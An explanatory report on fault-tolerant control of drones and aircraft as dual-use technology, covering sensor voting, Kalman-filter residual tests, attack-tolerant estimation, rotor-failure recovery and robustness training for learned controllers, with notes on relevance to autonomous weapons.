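# Dual-use risk of fault-tolerant autonomous control and oversight of military autonomous agents

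## What is fault-tolerant control, and why is it a dual-use technology?

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of control engineering concerned with keeping a machine stable and useful after part of it stops working properly. Aircraft designers developed much of it, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight for repairs, and engineers now also apply it to drones, cars, robots and industrial plants. A *fault* is a departure from normal behaviour by a sensor, motor or other part, such as a motor losing power, a height sensor reading too high or a rudder sticking. Fault-tolerant control limits how faults affect the machine's motion, but does not prevent them.

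A technology is *dual-use* if it has both civilian and military applications, as fault-tolerant control does. It can keep a drone flying after a motor fails, which makes a parcel drone less likely to fall on someone and an armed drone harder to bring down. How much that matters depends on what the controller contributes to each drone, which is easier to see in the civilian case.

### The control loop of a delivery drone

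Amazon uses a drone called the MK30 to deliver parcels in the United States. According to a noise assessment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the MK30 is an electric aircraft with six motors that takes off vertically, then flies on its wings, with the parcel in an internal compartment. To stay in the air, a drone like this repeats a control loop many times a second. Sensors measure quantities such as height, speed and rotation. Software combines those measurements with a model of how the drone moves to produce the *state estimate*, a running estimate of quantities such as position, speed and attitude (which way the drone is tilting). The controller compares the state estimate with what the drone should be doing and calculates a command for each motor. The motors change the drone's motion, the sensors measure the new motion, and the loop starts again.

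Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on resilience in computer-controlled machines, writes the loop as three equations, where *k* counts the time steps:

- *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ). The drone's next state depends on its present state *x*, the motor command *u* and any outside push *w*, such as wind.
- *y*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ, *v*ₖ). The sensor reading *y* depends on the true state and on measurement error *v*.
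- *u*ₖ = *π*(*x̂*ₖ, *r*ₖ). The command depends on the state estimate *x̂* and the goal *r*, for example "hold this height".

The hat on the last *x* means that the controller has only an estimate of the drone's state, not the true state. If the estimate is wrong, the controller will send the motors the wrong commands, even if the controller and motors are working properly.

### Faults, disturbances and attacks

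In December 2024, during a test in Oregon, an Amazon MK30 drone cut power to all six propellers at a height of 217 feet and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which recounts Bloomberg's reporting, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had given false readings. The software registered a landing and switched the propellers off, as it should when a drone is on the ground.

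Bulusu distinguishes three stages that fit the Oregon case well. A *fault* is a deviation in a signal, here the false reading. An *error* is the resulting deviation in the state estimate, here a height of zero. A *failure* occurs when the error breaks a condition that safety or the mission depends on, here staying in the air. Fault-tolerant control tries to keep a fault from becoming a failure. One way is to carry a second source of the same information, such as the backup sensor that Amazon's previous model had and the MK30 lacked.

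The cause of the false readings is less clear. In the Bloomberg account, a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the board's finding of probable cause, which cites an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention weather. Amazon has separately described dust interfering with an altitude sensor, though with no accident in service.

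An investigator would distinguish bad software, which is a fault, from rain or dust, which is a *disturbance*, something in the surroundings that acts on a machine in which nothing has broken. A third possibility, which nobody has suggested in the Oregon case, is a deliberate *attack*, in which a person feeds the sensor a false signal. Researchers have shown that attackers can do this to satellite navigation and lidar without touching the machine's software. Yet all three can give the controller the same reading, a height of zero, and the cause can't be identified from that reading alone.

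Bulusu classifies accidents and attacks together, treating an attack as a fault with a hostile origin. Attackers can make false data resemble ordinary sensor noise, and their interference is often brief and precise, so it is hard to distinguish from a disturbance using statistical checks. The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons similarly listed malfunctions, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks together as sources of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time.

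Fault-tolerant control is dual-use for a technical reason: a controller that can keep working when dust blinds a sensor can often do the same when an enemy blinds it on purpose, because it corrects for the bad data in the same way whatever the cause. But an enemy may also study the backup system and look for a way around it, so success against accidental faults is weaker evidence about performance in combat than it first appears.

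### Control, navigation and targeting

A drone can be resilient without being an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 policy, defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that the definition also covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided that they can select and strike targets without further input.

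Other governments have not adopted this wording, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed definition in international forums. The nearest thing to one is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of government experts on these weapons. It describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but the experts stipulated that no part has consensus until the whole text does. They had a newer version in June 2026, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the American text within 90 days, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still criticized the lack of a settled meaning for the term "autonomous weapons".

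For present purposes the disagreements matter less than something the American and UN wordings share: both turn on who or what picks the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, makes this point about the US directive, where the test is the human's role in targeting and the hardware is irrelevant. The same paper lists what a drone operator does over the radio link today, namely fly the machine, find the way, identify targets and pull the trigger. That list contains three functions worth keeping apart:

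- *Control* keeps the machine in motion and the right way up.
- *Navigation* establishes where it is and how to get somewhere else.
- *Targeting* decides what to strike.

Fault-tolerant control supplies control directly and a good part of navigation, since the state estimate includes position, but it does not supply targeting. A drone can recover from a dead motor without selecting a target, and the mathematics of the recovery is the same whether it carries a weapon or a parcel.

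Resilience and autonomy are therefore separate properties, and a weapon can have either without the other. An armed drone could survive heavy damage and still fall outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon because a person chose every target, while a drone that chose its own targets could crash at the first motor failure. The two properties are still more valuable together. CSIS observes that most unmanned systems fall or drift off course once they lose the link to their operator, and target-selection software is of little use on a machine that cannot determine its position. A fault-tolerant controller can thus remove an obstacle to autonomous weapons without being one itself. The boundary is also less clear in practice, because the same camera may be used to hold position and to look for targets.

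### Airliners and battle damage

In the early years of fault-tolerant control, military and civilian researchers worked on it at the same time, knew each other's results and borrowed from each other. People often picture dual use differently, with civilian engineers inventing something and armed forces adopting it later.

The civilian motive for fault-tolerant control came from airliners. In September 1982 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, held a workshop on "restructurable controls" at its Langley Research Center, and *Restructurable Controls* (Montoya, Howell and colleagues, 1983) compiles the proceedings. Two emergencies framed the discussion. On Delta Flight 1080, an elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) stuck, but the captain worked out that engine thrust could do part of its job and landed safely. The pilot of an American Airlines DC-10 at Chicago did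 not find a way to compensate, and the aircraft crashed. The organisers regarded both failures as unanticipated but solvable, if the right response had come within seconds. They hoped a computer could find that response by doing "the equivalent of several months design effort in a few seconds".

The workshop participants also simplified the problem by assuming that only a control surface or engine had broken, and that the sensors and flight computer still worked fully. Michael Athans of MIT, one of the speakers, set sensor failure aside because he said it was already "well in hand". The Oregon crashes, forty-two years later, suggest that this was optimistic, at least for small aircraft with few spare sensors.

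Another speaker, Duane Rubertus, came from the US Air Force's laboratories at Wright-Patterson in Ohio. His programme on self-repairing flight control had begun in 1980, two years before NASA's workshop, and an earlier Air Force study had looked at how to arrange an aircraft's controls so that it could survive gunfire. Rubertus attributed roughly 20 percent of combat aircraft losses to flight controls. He added that the aircraft that came back from Southeast Asia had very few holes around the control surfaces and the machinery that moves them. The likely reason was that aircraft hit there had not come back.

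Rubertus listed some of the same benefits as NASA and added military ones. His first priority, as it would be for an airline, was saving a damaged aircraft. After that, he wanted the pilot to be able to continue the mission, perhaps against a less demanding target. He also wanted commanders to be able to launch aircraft with known failures if enough parts still worked. He called the overall effect "force multiplication", meaning more sorties from the same fleet. So from the field's early years, some people in it saw resilience as a source of military strength as well as a safety feature.

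### The test on an unmanned aircraft

The Air Force tried the idea on a drone. Mears, Pruett and Houtz (1992), in *URV Flight Test of an Ada Implemented Self-Repairing Flight Control System*, describe flights in 1987 and 1989 with the XBQM-106, a propeller-driven research aircraft with a twelve-foot wingspan and a weight of about 200 pounds. They state the military purpose in the notation of combat survivability. Let *P*ₕ be the probability that the enemy hits the aircraft, and *P*(loss | hit) the probability that a hit destroys it. The risk of losing the aircraft to enemy fire is then

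*P*(loss) = *P*ₕ × *P*(loss | hit).

Flying low or fast can reduce the first term, while self-repair is meant to reduce the second. When one control surface failed, the software detected the failure and divided that surface's work among the healthy ones, so the pilot's commands had nearly the same effect as before.

The team simulated failures by moving a control surface to its central position and holding it there. In an initial set of flights, they supplied new control settings at the instant of failure to test the compensation alone. In later flights, the software also had to detect the failure. Mears and colleagues report acceptable performance in every failure case they flew. With one aileron (a wing surface that rolls the aircraft) disabled, the flaps and the other aileron almost restored normal handling, although the aircraft rolled more sluggishly and its nose swung further off line.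 Detection and compensation together took about 0.2 seconds, an estimate the team read from paper charts.

The flights showed that the method could work on an unmanned aircraft, but coping with battle damage remained an aim. A control surface frozen at its centre position is about the mildest damage that gunfire could do, and the team chose such failures because they were simple to handle. They never flew the rudder case because their model of the aircraft was too poor there and produced impractically large commands. To avoid false alarms, they set the detection thresholds so high that the aircraft had to manoeuvre hard before the software could detect a failure. The aircraft was also easy enough to fly that its pilot could control it with a failed surface and no help from the software.

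A human pilot flew the aircraft by remote control throughout this early military demonstration, so the aircraft did not choose its own destination or target. The self-repair software ran on a computer on the ground and sent new settings up by radio, so an enemy who damaged the aircraft could also have blocked the repair by jamming that link. Later, the Air Force researchers Oppenheimer and Doman (2006) argued in *Efficient Reconfiguration and Recovery from Damage for Air Vehicles* that autonomous vehicles need algorithms to take over a human pilot's role in adapting to failures and damage, and they looked for methods that could run on board.

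The 1980s drone combined military and civilian technology. Its failure-detection code came from an F-16 fighter programme, and its flight computer used a chip mass-produced for car engines. The Air Force then cleared the report, including the program code, for unlimited public release and made it available to foreign countries. This history rules out a simple one-way flow of technology between the military and civilian sectors, though it doesn't prove that any particular civilian product descends from a military one.

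This history leaves two questions. The first is whether this kind of resilience transfers to weapons, when an opponent is trying to cause the faults and the radio link may be lost. The second is whether anyone can limit its use if it does transfer, since a parcel drone needs the same loop and a government has been publishing the methods for decades.

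## How does a controller keep working when sensors fail?

A controller acts on an estimate of the machine's state, so it can keep working with a bad sensor only if that estimate stays close to the true state. To keep the estimate close, the software needs to check each reading against another sensor measuring the same quantity or against a prediction from a model of how the machine moves. Engineers can also train a controller on data that includes failures, but methods built on an explicit model are older and easier to analyse, and common drone autopilots already use them.

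### Voting between duplicate sensors

Suppose a drone carries two height sensors, and one reads 60 metres while the other reads zero. At least one is wrong, but the software can't tell which from these readings alone, and averaging them to get 30 metres doesn't help. If a third sensor reads 61 metres, the software can take the middle value, 60 metres, and ignore the outlier. As long as only one of the three sensors is faulty, the middle value is either a healthy reading or between two healthy readings.

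Large airliners generally carry three airspeed sensors and three sensors for *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on RECONFIGURE, a European research project in which Airbus took part, describes the standard practice. The flight computers cross-check the duplicate sensors and switch to a more robust, predesigned control law when they detect something abnormal. This is safe, but the pilots lose some automatic help and have to work harder.

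Voting fails when several sensors go wrong in the same way. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of its lease. BEA, the French accident investigator, found that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 had stopped moving in level flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had got into at least two of the three sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft, and it later froze. The crew did not know this. They were slowing down to test the aircraft's low-speed protection, which the blocked sensors had disabled, according to the case summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. Two sensors frozen at similar angles agree, so a simple vote would treat the healthy third sensor as faulty.

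Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together. Ice that blocks a vane on the fuselage doesn't affect a gyroscope inside. But an attacker can choose which sensors to corrupt and make their false readings agree, so it matters how many corrupted sensors a controller can tolerate in the worst case.

### How many sensors can be wrong at once?

Take *p* equivalent sensors, all measuring the same quantity, and suppose an attacker can make *s* of them report anything at all. With four sensors and two of them false, the controller might see two readings of 60 metres and two of zero. Either pair could be the false one. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however much computing power it has. Recovery is guaranteed only if the healthy sensors form a majority:

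*s* < *p*/2.

One false sensor therefore requires three in total, and two require five.

Real machines are more complicated because their sensors measure different things. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) works out how many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate in such a system. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) gives the condition in its usual form: to tolerate *s* corrupted sensors, the estimator must be able to determine the state from the sensors that remain after any 2*s* are removed. The number is 2*s* because two different estimates of the state can both fit the data if a different set of *s* sensors is assumed to be corrupted for each. Only the sensors outside both sets can show which estimate is wrong.

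*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example in which a controller cannot recover the true state even though most of its sensors are correct. Two of its five sensors are false, and any two sensors are enough to determine the state. Sensors 2 and 3 indicate one state, sensors 4 and 5 indicate another, and sensor 1 is consistent with both, so the controller cannot tell which pair is false. A drone with one satellite receiver, one barometer and one camera may similarly tolerate fewer false sensors than a simple count suggests.

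*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) describes the ceiling of one half as an inherent limitation of linear systems, the class that most of this theory covers. It finds no such general ceiling for corrupted motor commands, where the limit depends on the machine. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the exact state with more than half of the sensors under attack. They work only under certain conditions, although the paper argues that an attacker would find it very hard to make them fail. A designer who must guarantee recovery from every possible set of false readings still needs more than half of the sensors to be uncompromised.

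### Predicting what a sensor should read

Extra sensors add weight and cost, which matters on a small drone. A model of the drone's motion can provide some of the same protection without them, since a drone that was at 60 metres a tenth of a second ago can't be on the ground now.

The standard tool is the *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that combines predictions with measurements according to how uncertain each one is. It starts from the last state estimate and uses accelerometers and gyroscopes, which sense acceleration and rotation, to calculate where the drone should be now. From that it predicts what another sensor, such as a satellite receiver, ought to report. The difference between the two is the *residual*:

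*r* = *y* − *ŷ*,

where *y* is the measured reading and *ŷ* the predicted one. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. If the prediction and the receiver are equally uncertain and the residual is 8 metres, the estimate moves by 4 metres. With a poor receiver it would move less.

The filter also corrects quantities that the sensor does not measure. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source drone autopilot, explains that satellite positions can correct errors in velocity, angles and gyroscope bias as well. This works because the errors are linked. If the estimated tilt is slightly wrong, the predicted position drifts in a particular direction, and the filter can use that drift to correct the tilt, so one sensor can partly make up for another.

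### Testing the residual

Some residual is normal, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The software needs to decide when it is too large to be noise. A common test divides the residual by its standard deviation σ, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor, and squares the result:

score = (*r*/σ)².

Suppose a position reading lies 12 metres from the prediction and σ is 4 metres. The score is (12/4)² = 9. This exceeds the threshold of 6.63, so the filter rejects the reading and continues with its prediction. The threshold is 6.63 because, if the noise is normally distributed, a healthy sensor's score exceeds that value only 1 percent of the time.

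Autopilots run checks of this kind in flight. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a test ratio logged for each type of sensor. The filter rejects readings whose ratio is above 1, and ratios below 0.3 are typical in flight when the sensor data are good. Dividing the example's score by its threshold gives a ratio of about 1.4.

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the test rejects a good reading about every 20 seconds from a receiver that reports five times a second, so a single rejection doesn't prove a fault. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through, a compromise that the Air Force team accepted in its 1980s drone flights. Even at a threshold of 6.63, the test accepts any reading within about 10.3 metres of the prediction. It therefore works well when a sensor suddenly produces wildly wrong readings, but poorly against false data that resembles noise.

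The protection also weakens after a long stretch without good position readings, because the filter's prediction becomes less certain and σ grows. If σ reaches 20 metres, the same 12-metre residual scores 0.36 and passes easily.

### Finding the faulty part

A large residual shows that a sensor reading and the model's prediction disagree, but the prediction may be wrong. If a motor has failed, the model will predict motion that does not happen, and healthy sensors will appear to be wrong. The software therefore has to *isolate* the fault, which means working out which part caused the disagreement.

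PX4, another open-source autopilot, can do this by running several Kalman filters at once, each with a different combination of sensors. A drone with two inertial units (packages of accelerometers and gyroscopes) and two compasses can run four. If one compass goes wrong, its readings conflict with the other data in the two filters that use it, and the software switches to a filter that uses the other compass. The software needs the model and the other sensors to tell which compass is wrong, because two compasses alone could only reveal a disagreement. According to the PX4 manual, a single filter protects against lost data but not against readings too inaccurate for the filter and control loops to compensate for.

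RECONFIGURE's partners tried to extend the principle to airliners. They worked on cases in which two or even all three of the airspeed or angle-of-attack sensors were faulty, which voting cannot handle. The software had to identify the bad sensors and still supply a usable value. CORDIS reports tests in Airbus simulators but places the results at level 4 on the nine-level technical maturity scale, far from a certified system.

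Once the software has isolated a faulty sensor, it can stop using that sensor. A faulty motor or control surface is harder to deal with because the machine itself now behaves differently.

### Fixed margin or diagnosis?

A *passive* fault-tolerant controller uses one design with enough margin to work in both healthy and damaged conditions, without diagnosing what has failed. An *active* one diagnoses the failure and then changes its design to suit, which engineers call *reconfiguration*.

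*Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (Cai and Lovera, 2025) presents a passive design for a drone with eight lifting rotors and a wing. It focuses on the few seconds when the drone accelerates from a hover to wing-borne flight at 13 metres per second. The controller's settings change with airspeed, based on six design points, but not in response to faults. Cai and Lovera treat damage as uncertainty in the model and require the controller to work with up to a 60 percent loss of control force.

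Cai and Lovera tested the controller only in simulation. In one case, a rotor lost half its thrust and the tail and wing surfaces lost a fifth of their effect. The average roll error was 0.54 degrees, compared with 1.26 for a similar controller that did not adjust to airspeed and 4.71 for a standard design. The new controller also did best with three rotors at half thrust. All three controllers kept the drone flying in both cases, so the simulations show a gain in precision but not in survival. The mathematical guarantee did not hold at or near a hover, where Cai and Lovera suggest that a pilot could easily take over, but a drone without a pilot would not have that option.

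An ordinary quadrotor has no spare rotors, so margin alone helps it only a little. When one rotor stops, the opposite one must slow almost to a stop to keep the drone level, and the other two carry most of the weight. The turning forces of the rotors no longer cancel out, so the drone spins. The controller usually gives up control of heading and uses the remaining rotors to control tilt and height.

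Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built an active system that does this without advance warning of the failure. It proceeds in three steps:

- *Detection and isolation.* The software compares each motor's actual speed with the commanded speed, which reveals a jammed motor. If a propeller comes off, the motor keeps turning, so the software also compares the expected thrust with the drone's measured motion.
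- *Reconfiguration.* It sets the failed rotor's available thrust to zero in the model. The controller, which repeatedly plans its commands about a second ahead, then plans with the rotors that are left.
- *Replanning.* The route planner lowers its limit on acceleration, because the damaged drone can't turn or brake as hard.

In one experiment, an operator jammed a motor on a hovering drone by hitting the propeller with a wooden stick. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone dropped from 1.0 metre to 0.45 metres, then climbed back while spinning at 11 radians per second, or almost two turns a second. In another test, a drone with a failed rotor flew at 0.8 metres per second through about 30 by 20 metres of forest, with gaps of less than a metre between trees. It kept to its planned path with a typical error of 9 centimetres.

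The team's simulations show how much the speed of diagnosis matters. Zhou and colleagues combined their controller with an older detection method and compared the results over sets of 20 flights. When the drone was hovering, both versions always survived. Following a curved path at 2 metres per second was harder:

| Failure in moving flight | Detection time, new method | Flights survived | Detection time, older method | Flights survived |
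|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller lost | 0.184 s | 90% | 0.253 s | 60% |
| Motor stopped | 0.028 s | 100% | 0.225 s | 70% |

A 0.07-second difference in detecting a lost propeller was associated with a 30-point difference in survival, although 20 flights is a small sample. An active controller can handle a much larger failure than a passive one, but only if it diagnoses the failure quickly and correctly. A false alarm could make it shut off a healthy rotor. Zhou and colleagues recorded no false alarms in these simulations, but their system does not yet handle the loss of two rotors, and they expect strong wind to degrade it. They also fitted the drone with small plates to slow its spin, so the results depend on hardware as well as software.

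Some researchers are trying to prove that a controller will cope with failures, in addition to testing it. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) presents a design with provable safety guarantees for a quadrotor following a path when a rotor suddenly fails. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so it doesn't cover damage that the model leaves out.

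### A damaged Boeing 747 in the simulator

The best-documented test on a large aircraft is based on El Al Flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter that lost both engines on its right wing after leaving Amsterdam on 4 October 1992. It crashed into an apartment building as the crew tried to return. The official investigation concluded that a successful landing had been highly improbable. But researchers at Delft University of Technology and NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, later reconstructed the flight from its data recorder and concluded that the aircraft was recoverable with unconventional use of its controls.

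NLR's *Intelligent Flight Control Systems Evaluation for Loss-of-Control Recovery and Prevention* (2017) describes tests in which airline pilots flew this damaged aircraft in Delft's motion simulator. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation Results of New Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Smaili and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller account. In this active controller, a Kalman filter estimated the aircraft's state, and a second algorithm used that estimate to keep updating a model of the forces on the aircraft, including the effects of damage. The controller then used the model to calculate which control-surface positions would produce the motion the pilot wanted.

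Five pilots qualified on the Boeing 747 each flew the aircraft with conventional controls and with the new controller, and half of the pilots began with each. They climbed, banked and lined up with the runway, then rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Scores of 1 to 3 are level 1, 4 to 6 are level 2, and 7 to 9 are level 3.

| Condition | Conventional controls | New controller |
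|---|---|---|
| No failure | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Both right engines lost | Level 2 | About level 1 |
| Rudder stuck hard over | Level 2, with some level 3 | About level 2 |

The new controller made the aircraft without its right engines feel nearly normal. It helped less with the stuck rudder. In a run with conventional controls, that failure rolled the aircraft about 30 degrees to the left, and the pilot needed full opposite wheel and uneven engine thrust to recover. The new controller stopped the turn by itself, but it did not restore the original heading or use engine thrust to balance the aircraft, and left it flying slightly sideways. Pilots generally used less physical effort with the new controller, but the speed of their control movements, a common measure of mental workload, showed no clear change.

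The abstract of the NLR paper overstates the results when it says that the pilots "experienced no difficulties in conducting a safe approach and landing". Every run stopped at 500 feet, because nobody had a reliable model of the damaged aircraft close to the ground. The pilots also knew which failure was coming and when. Lombaerts and colleagues thought this made the comparison of handling fairer, but it removed the surprise of a real emergency. In one run with the engines missing and the new controller on, the pilot let the aircraft slow below its minimum controllable speed. It rolled to the right, and although the pilot eventually steadied it, it could no longer reach the runway.

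The new controller worked so well that it hid the damage, which may have contributed to that loss of control. The aircraft felt healthy until the control surfaces ran out of travel. A fault-tolerant controller can make better use of the remaining control force, but it can't create more. NLR describes the resulting deterioration as "clifflike" and recommends showing pilots how much of the aircraft's safe range of speeds and manoeuvres is left. If there is no pilot, the software that chooses the speed and route needs the same information.

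In 2010, Lombaerts and colleagues wrote that no commercial or military aircraft used a certified reconfigurable controller. Computing power was one obstacle. The new controller took 2.6 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, compared with 0.02 milliseconds for the conventional one, and NLR considered this probably too slow for aircraft hardware. Computing power now constrains small drones less. The predictive controller in the stick experiment averaged 1.9 milliseconds per step on the drone's onboard computer.

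### Flying without position fixes

The 747 pilots had working instruments, and Zhou and colleagues' quadrotor could use lidar to find its position. A harder case arises when a drone loses its only source of position, for example because it has rejected its satellite readings or someone is jamming the signal. It can then *coast* on its accelerometers and gyroscopes, adding up small movements from the last known position. Errors add up too. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the position error after time *t* is

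error = ½*bt*².

A constant acceleration error *b* of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, makes the estimated position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A tilt estimate that is off by 0.06 degrees is enough to cause this, because the software then counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. Better sensors reduce *b*, but the position error still grows with the square of time.

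A camera can slow the drift. Software tracks how distinctive points on the ground move between images and, given a measure of the drone's height, works out its speed. The position error then comes from errors in the measured speed, so it grows more slowly. A constant speed error of 0.05 metres per second would put the position out by 3 metres after one minute and 30 metres after ten.

To limit drift, the drone has to compare what it senses with something whose location is known. It can match camera images to stored pictures of the area, or match the rise and fall of the ground beneath it to a height map, which is called *terrain matching*. A good match gives a new position and lets the filter correct its velocity and sensor errors. In the example above, a match every minute that fully corrected position and speed would keep drift to about 18 metres, plus the match's own error. But flat ground,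 open water, fog or an outdated map can prevent a match or produce a false one, so the filter has to test each match as it would any other reading.

Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors*, tested camera navigation by switching off one rotor of a quadrotor in flight and having it hold or change position using only a camera, a height sensor and an inertial unit. Earlier flights with a failed rotor had relied on satellite positioning or on external cameras tracking the drone. The controller did not have to detect the failure itself.

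The damaged drone spun at more than 20 radians per second, over three turns a second, and this upset the other sensors. The spin pushed on the accelerometer with a force of up to 1 g, so the usual method of estimating tilt, which assumes that the accelerometer mainly senses gravity, gave large errors. Sun and colleagues corrected for the spin in software. It also blurred the camera images, so they compared a standard camera with an *event camera*, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The table gives the typical position error while the drone tried to hover in one place:

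| Light level | Standard camera | Event camera |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lux (bright office) | 0.50 m | 0.48 m |
| 100 lux | 0.93 m | 0.42 m |
| 50 lux | Crashed | 0.58 m |
| 10 lux | Crashed | 0.89 m |
| 1 lux | Failed | Failed |

With the standard camera, the drone flew with half a metre of error in good light but crashed in dim light. Sun and colleagues judged the accuracy sufficient to bring a damaged drone to a safe landing area. Their outdoor flight covered only four metres each way in daylight, so the experiment is not evidence about long journeys. It does show that faults may be linked even when the parts are independent. The camera was in working order and might have coped with the dim light on an undamaged drone, but it failed here because a motor had stopped.

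## How do learned controllers cope with missing or false inputs?

Sun and colleagues wrote their correction for the damaged quadrotor's spin by hand. That approach requires an engineer to foresee each fault and model its effects. A *learned controller* gets its rule for choosing actions from training, so its designers can include faults in the training and let it learn how to respond. How well it copes depends heavily on which faults they include, how often, and for how long.

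Most of the controllers discussed here come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its rule to earn more. For a hovering drone, the reward might rise as the drone nears a target point and fall when it hits the ground. *MARCH* (2026), a paper on walking robots, writes the quantity to maximise in its standard form:

*J*(*π*) = E[ Σₖ *γ*ᵏ *r*ₖ ].

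Here *π* is the controller's rule, *r*ₖ is the reward at time step *k*, and *γ* is a number, usually just below 1, that makes earlier rewards count more. E is the average over many attempts. The rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

Nearly all of the attempts take place in simulation, where crashes cost nothing and thousands of copies of a machine can practise at once.

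### Hiding sensors during training

The simplest way to prepare a controller for missing data is *sensor dropout*, which hides some inputs at random during training. Let *o* be the list of sensor readings and *m* a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The controller receives

*õ* = *m* × *o*,

multiplied entry by entry, so a 1 lets a reading through and a 0 blanks it out. Training then maximises the reward averaged over masks as well as over attempts:

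*J*(*π*) = Eₘ[ E[ Σₖ *γ*ᵏ *r*ₖ | *m* ] ].

Because this is an average, a combination of faults that is rare in training has little influence on the rule. If a drone has five sensors and each drops out independently 20 percent of the time, all five are present in 33 percent of the training samples (0.8⁵) and all five are absent in 0.03 percent (0.2⁵).

| Sensors missing | Share of training samples |
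|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

Independent dropout almost never hides all five sensors at once, so a controller that crashed every time this happened would lose almost no average reward. Yet real faults often disable several sensors together because they have a common cause. Jamming can remove every input that depends on radio, and darkness can do the same to cameras. If the program draws a new mask at every time step, simulated blackouts are also too short, since a total blackout would usually last a fraction of a second. Designers can correct both problems by hiding related sensors together and for longer.

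If the software replaces a missing height reading with zero, the controller can't distinguish it from a true height of zero. One solution is to add a second input that indicates whether the reading is valid. That input would have helped in the Oregon crashes only if something had already recognised the false lidar reading as invalid.

The choice of which sensors to hide during training also matters. In *La-JEPA* (2026), a study of robot-arm controllers, hiding only the wrist camera led to 11.4 percent success when testers changed the camera viewpoints, compared with 43.8 percent for hiding either camera.

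Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested dropout on a real two-armed robot. The robot learned six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug, by imitating 100 human demonstrations of each. It received images from three cameras, a written instruction, and the currents in its motors, which indicate how hard it is pushing. With ordinary training and all inputs working, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials. When the team hid all three cameras together for a random 10 percent of the short action sequences the controller generates, it succeeded in only 2 of 30. If each camera had failed independently at the same rate, all three would have failed together only 0.1 percent of the time.

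To fix this, the team measured which kind of input the network weighted most heavily during training and hid that one. They also added a term to the training objective that favoured a balance between inputs. The resulting controller succeeded in 15 of 30 trials both with and without the interruptions. A version that hid inputs at random, without the balancing term, succeeded in only 4 of 30 even when every sensor worked, so hiding inputs carelessly can do more harm than good. The new controller may also be less precise. With its cameras working, it failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary one succeeded three times. Each task had only five trials, so the individual results are noisy, and Shikada and colleagues did not test a long loss of vision.

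### Varying the physics and remembering the past

A simulated drone never behaves exactly like the real one, and a controller can learn behaviour that works only in the simulator. *Domain randomisation* reduces this risk by changing the simulated physics between attempts. If the controller can handle many slightly different simulated drones, the real one may be similar enough for it to handle too.

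In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach a drone to recover after a fall. The drone starts on the ground in any position, including upside down, and must take off and hover. In simulation, the team varied the drone's thrust and inertia by up to 10 percent, pushed it with random forces of up to a tenth of its weight, and added noise and delays to its sensors. Training with 2,048 simulated drones took about 30 minutes on a desktop computer.

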